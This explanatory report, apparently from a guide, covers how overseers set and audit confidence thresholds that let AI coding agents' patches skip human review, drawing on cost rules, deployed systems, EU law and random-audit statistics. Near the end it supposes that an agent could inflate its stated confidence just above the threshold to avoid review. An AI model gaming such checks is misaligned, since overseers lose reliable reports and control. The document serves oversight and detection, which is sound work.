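An overseer choosing between two displays can assign them to reviewers at random and compare the decisions. This works better than asking reviewers which display they trust more. In the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, trust ratings hardly differed between displays, even though the displays changed what people did. The overseer should count separately how often reviewers accept good patches and how often they catch bad ones, because a display that encourages people to follow the agent leads them to accept more good patches but can also lead them to miss more bad ones. Overall accuracy can rise even when a display encourages reviewers to over-rely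 on the system's output, a tendency the EU's AI Act calls automation bias.

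## Setting review thresholds and auditing them

Review takes time and money, so an overseer has to decide which work to review. The overseer can set a threshold by weighing the time and money a review would take against the harm a failure would do, then review a patch if the corrected probability that it works falls below that threshold.

### The cost rule

Let p be the corrected probability that a patch works, L the cost of a failure that nobody catches, and c the cost of a review. Merging without review has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. If a reviewer would catch every failure, reviewing costs c and nothing more. Merging without review is therefore no more expensive when

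(1 − p) × L ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c/L

If an undetected failure costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, merging without review is justified only if p, the probability that the patch works, is at least 95%, the break-even point. An agent's raw report of 95% just meets this threshold. But if only 45% of the patches with that report work, as with the retrained agent in the earlier example, merging without review has an expected loss of 0.55 × $1,000, or $550, eleven times the price of a review.

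L should include only the extra cost of missing a failure, since someone has to write a new patch even when a reviewer catches it. L also varies from patch to patch, so a single threshold would be too strict for some patches and too lax for others. An error in the documentation might cost $100, which puts the threshold at 50%, while a fault in the payment system might cost $20,000, which puts it at 99.75%.

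Some agents' stated confidence should never exempt a patch from review. For an agent with an AUROC of 0.58 and a base rate of 35%, a confidence report one standard deviation above the midpoint gave a corrected probability of success of only 42%. Merging such a patch without review makes sense only if an undetected failure costs less than about $86.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose that reviewers catch a share d of the failures, and that they wrongly reject a share f of the working patches, at a cost of K each. Merging without review is then no more expensive when

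(1 − p) × d × L ≤ c + p × f × K

If reviewers catch 60% of failures and reject no good patches, the threshold falls from 95% to 91.7%. If they also reject 5% of good patches, and each of those rejections costs $200, it falls to 90.2%. The threshold falls because each review prevents less harm, not because the agent is more reliable.

Poor review can also make an agent not worth using. Suppose a working patch is worth $200 and the corrected probability is 45%:

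| Decision | Expected value if reviewers catch every failure | Expected value if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Merge without review | −$460 | −$460 |
| Review first | $40 | −$180 |
| Discard the patch | $0 | $0 |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured how unreliable review can be. It assigns codes to written accounts of workplace injuries, and Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, reports that two experts who code the same accounts agree about 70% of the time. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Measure) compared the Bureau's manual process and a computer program with an expert panel's codes for 1,000 cases. The program was more accurate on all five types of code, with 62% to 88% of cases right depending on the type, compared with 52% to 85% for the manual process.

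People can still be better on the cases where the program is unsure, so Measure describes choosing the threshold by trial. For each possible threshold, the Bureau uses the program's codes for cases where its confidence is above the threshold and human codes for those below, then scores the combined set against the panel. It keeps the threshold that scores best. This method doesn't require an estimate of d, because the score already reflects the reviewers' mistakes, but it gives all errors equal weight.

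*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a useful safeguard for automated reading of financial documents. The overseer sets limits on error and review effort in advance, looks for a threshold that meets them on one set of cases, and tests it on another. If no threshold meets the limits, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing. The overseer must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The proposal is theoretical and includes no trial with reviewers.

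If reviewers don't have time for every patch that the cost rule says to review, the overseer should prioritize those where review would prevent the largest expected loss, (1 − p) × d × L. These may not be the patches with the lowest p. If reviewers catch 60% of failures, reviewing a payment patch with a 97% chance of working saves $360 on average, while reviewing a documentation patch with a 60% chance saves $24. Patches that exceed the limit and can't get a review should wait, since a shortage of reviewers doesn't make them safer to merge.

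### Systems that already send cases to people

The US Census Bureau codes more than two million written descriptions of jobs and industries each year. In late 2025 it began using a language model for part of this work, as Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*. The model gives a probability for each possible code. The reported review threshold of 0.82 leads to an error rate of about 6%, the highest rate the Bureau allows its clerks. The share of cases that need no clerk rose from 28% under the old program to 52%.

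The cost rule concerns each case separately, so matching the clerks' average error is not the same as applying it. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, a case right at the threshold has an 18% chance of error. Sending it to a clerk is worthwhile only if clerks do sufficiently better on such cases, and comparing averages can't show whether they do.

Islam found a similar spread in the company test of Jev on banking messages. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, and 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold set from the company's own labels to keep accuracy at 95% would let about 58% to 60% of the messages skip human review. Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero for 6.2% of messages, so using its second choice would not have corrected these errors.

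*AI improves mammogram interpretation*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that tested a comparable rule on past breast screening mammograms. The AI gave a probability of cancer and a measure of its own uncertainty. It decided alone only when the uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the remaining exams. The researchers chose thresholds using half the patients and tested them on the other half.

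The AI decided 38% of the exams. RSNA reports that the combined system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 under standard reading. These results come from old exams, so they can't show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the exams the AI was uncertain about. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar have proposed dividing radiology cases this way, but Rajpurkar called the use of AI in American radiology "surprisingly low" in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

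Content moderation relies far more on automatic decisions. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all Meta employees, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review. People mostly check samples of the decisions afterwards. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without prior human review, and that it later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. Both figures are TikTok's own, and neither shows which score or threshold it uses.

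GitHub uses a coding agent's stated confidence to decide which of its changes need human review. GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes how its Copilot agent sorts bug reports and requests, attaching a confidence level to each change, such as adding a label or closing a report. A repository setting determines which changes take effect immediately and which wait for a person. By default, only high-confidence changes take effect immediately. The documentation gives no accuracy figures for any level, so administrators have to collect their own. Copilot can also approve code changes in place of a human reviewer, but this option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

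*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines several signals. A language model reads each change and must classify every part of it as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. For most sources of changes, a separate model's risk score must also fall below a set percentile of all changes, such as the 20th or 50th. A percentile determines how many changes qualify but not how often they fail, so it can't replace p in the cost rule.

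RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed had a third of the reversal rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. But RADAR handles only changes that already look safe, so both rates would probably be lower even if its review caught nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal.

The developer-tools company Vercel uses a risk label instead of a number to decide which code changes can skip human review. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how a language model labels each change high or low risk, and low-risk changes can skip review. Engineers reversed none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway, a difference that could easily be chance. The one change that caused an incident was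 labeled high risk, and a human reviewer had approved it.

| System | Score used | Who sets the threshold | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census job coding | Model's probability for each code | Census Bureau | Census Bureau |
| Breast screening | Probability of cancer and its uncertainty | The researchers | The researchers, from past exams |
| GitHub issue sorting | Agent's stated confidence level | Repository administrators | No results in the documentation |
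| Meta's RADAR | Reviewing model's confidence and a risk score | Organisations within Meta | Meta |
| Vercel code review | Model's high-risk or low-risk label | Vercel | Vercel |

The results for coding agents therefore come only from the companies that built the systems. They show that automatic merging is feasible on a large scale, but they are weak evidence about how often it lets faults through.

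### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Most coding agents are not in this category.

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used, and known circumstances that may affect it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.
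- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and a declaration of that level in the instructions.

None of these duties applies yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Providers will also have to monitor their systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the European Commission must issue guidance on this, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

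The three articles don't set a review threshold or require calibrated confidence for individual cases. A provider's overall accuracy figure also can't replace the overseer's own base rate.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*). But Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison point out that the law neither defines accuracy nor requires a target in advance. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms' first reports in the EU's new standard format and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at every platform.

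### Accepted cases leave no labels

Once a threshold is in use, reviewers label only the patches below it. The record stops growing for patches above it, where errors do the most damage because no reviewer can catch a faulty patch before it reaches users.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches a month that pass the 95% threshold, and 97% of them work. A change in its tools then lowers the success rate to 85%. Failures rise from 30 to 150 a month, and their cost rises from $30,000 to $150,000, although reviewing all 1,000 patches would cost only $50,000. All the overseer's new outcomes come from patches below the threshold, so if those are as good as before, the record shows no change and refitting the map wouldn't help.

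Complaints and reversals give only a minimum for the number of failures. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison imagine a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If the reversals all correct real mistakes, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have missed its target, even if 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken. But a low number of appeals doesn't show that the platform met its target, because many people never appeal.

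Vercel's result has the same limitation. None of the 671 changes was reversed, and from this Vercel calculates an upper bound of 0.6% on the reversal rate. That bound also applies to the rate of faulty changes only if engineers notice and reverse every faulty change.

### Random audits of accepted work

The remedy is to pick some accepted patches at random and check them as thoroughly as possible. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of finding no failures in n audits is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

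q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 audits and no failures, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. At $50 each, those audits cost $15,000. Each failure found raises the bound:

| Failures in 300 audits | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

The bound also depends on what share of failures the auditors catch. If they catch only 60%, 300 audits that find no failures limit the true failure rate to about 1.7%. An audit should therefore be more thorough than an ordinary review, with extra tests or a second reader.

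The failure rate can be acceptable on average but too high among patches just above the threshold. Suppose 9,000 accepted patches have corrected probabilities of 98% or more, and 1,000 are between 95% and 98%. The overseer audits 150 from each group and finds no failures in the higher group and 15 in the lower one. The estimated failure rate is 1% over all 10,000 patches but 10% in the lower group, which is twice what the cost rule allows. The overseer should raise the threshold to 98%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) likewise samples answers from each confidence band separately for human checking.

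An overseer can also let the audits adjust the threshold. In the simplest method from Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, people check every case below the threshold and a random share γ of the cases above it. Each time they find a failure, the threshold τ changes:

new τ = τ + η × (1 − π − α)/π

Here π is the chance that a case is checked, which is 1 for cases below the threshold and γ for cases above it. The overseer chooses α, the share of all failures that may escape review, and the step size η. With γ at 5% and α at 10%, a failure above the threshold raises the threshold by 17η, and a failure below it lowers the threshold by 0.1η. The upward step is much larger because each failure found by a 5% spot check represents about 20 failures among the accepted cases.

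Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of failures that escape review stays within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of the target α, where n is the expected number of failures. With η and γ both at 0.05, that is within 4 percentage points with 1,000 expected failures. The proof doesn't require confidence to be calibrated or even informative. Better scores only reduce the number of reviews. In tests that included GPT-4o's stated probabilities on two text-labelling tasks, the share that escaped was generally close to the target.

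The proof assumes that auditors never make mistakes. It also limits the share of failures that escape, not the failure rate among accepted patches. If 650 of an agent's 1,000 patches fail, letting 10% of the failures escape means merging 65 faulty patches. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version that limits escaped failures as a share of all cases, which would suit such an agent better.

An overseer who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every audit, and stops at the first good result, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that allows repeated checks. The method uses AI judges to reduce the number of human labels, but its validity depends on the random human audits, so it remained valid in simulations where the judges were biased or made strongly correlated errors.

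The overseer can also use the audited patches to fit the next recalibration map. If the overseer reviews every patch below the threshold and audits 5% of those accepted above it, each audited patch should count 20 times in the fit. Otherwise the map will give too little weight to patches above the threshold.

### Signs that the correction has expired

A new model version is the easiest sign to notice that a threshold may no longer hold. The overseer should then return to reviewing everything until new outcomes support the threshold. If 59 randomly chosen patches with stated confidence above the threshold all work, the overseer can be 95% confident that the average failure rate of such patches is below 5%. Meta also requires a recent record before one of its AI tools can merge changes for a standard task without review. Each task needs 60 days with no production incidents, few reversals and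 a minimum number of merged changes.

A cluster of reports just above the threshold is another sign that an agent may be inflating its confidence, since an agent that gains from skipping review has a reason to report slightly more than the threshold requires. Agents favour round numbers, so a peak at 95% is not suspicious by itself, and the overseer should compare it with reports from before the threshold existed. If 4% of reports used to fall between 95% and 97%, about 40 of the next 1,000 should fall there too, give or take 12. If 120 do, the overseer should audit that group immediately.

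The most direct sign is a gap between audited and predicted accuracy. If 300 audited patches have an average corrected probability of 97%, the overseer should expect nine failures, and will usually find between 4 and 15. Finding 16 or more is good evidence that the map's probabilities are now too high.

The share of cases that pass the threshold can give an earlier warning, because it can be measured without labels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' program assigned 90% of occupation codes automatically in 2019 and 65% in 2020, according to *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). A change of this size doesn't prove that accuracy has changed, but it is a good reason to audit more cases.

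Before starting, the overseer should decide which results would lead them to suspend automatic acceptance. Vercel planned to end its experiment if engineers reversed more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual rate. An overseer who runs random audits can instead set a limit on failed audits, such as 16 in 300, and so doesn't have to wait for users to find the faults.
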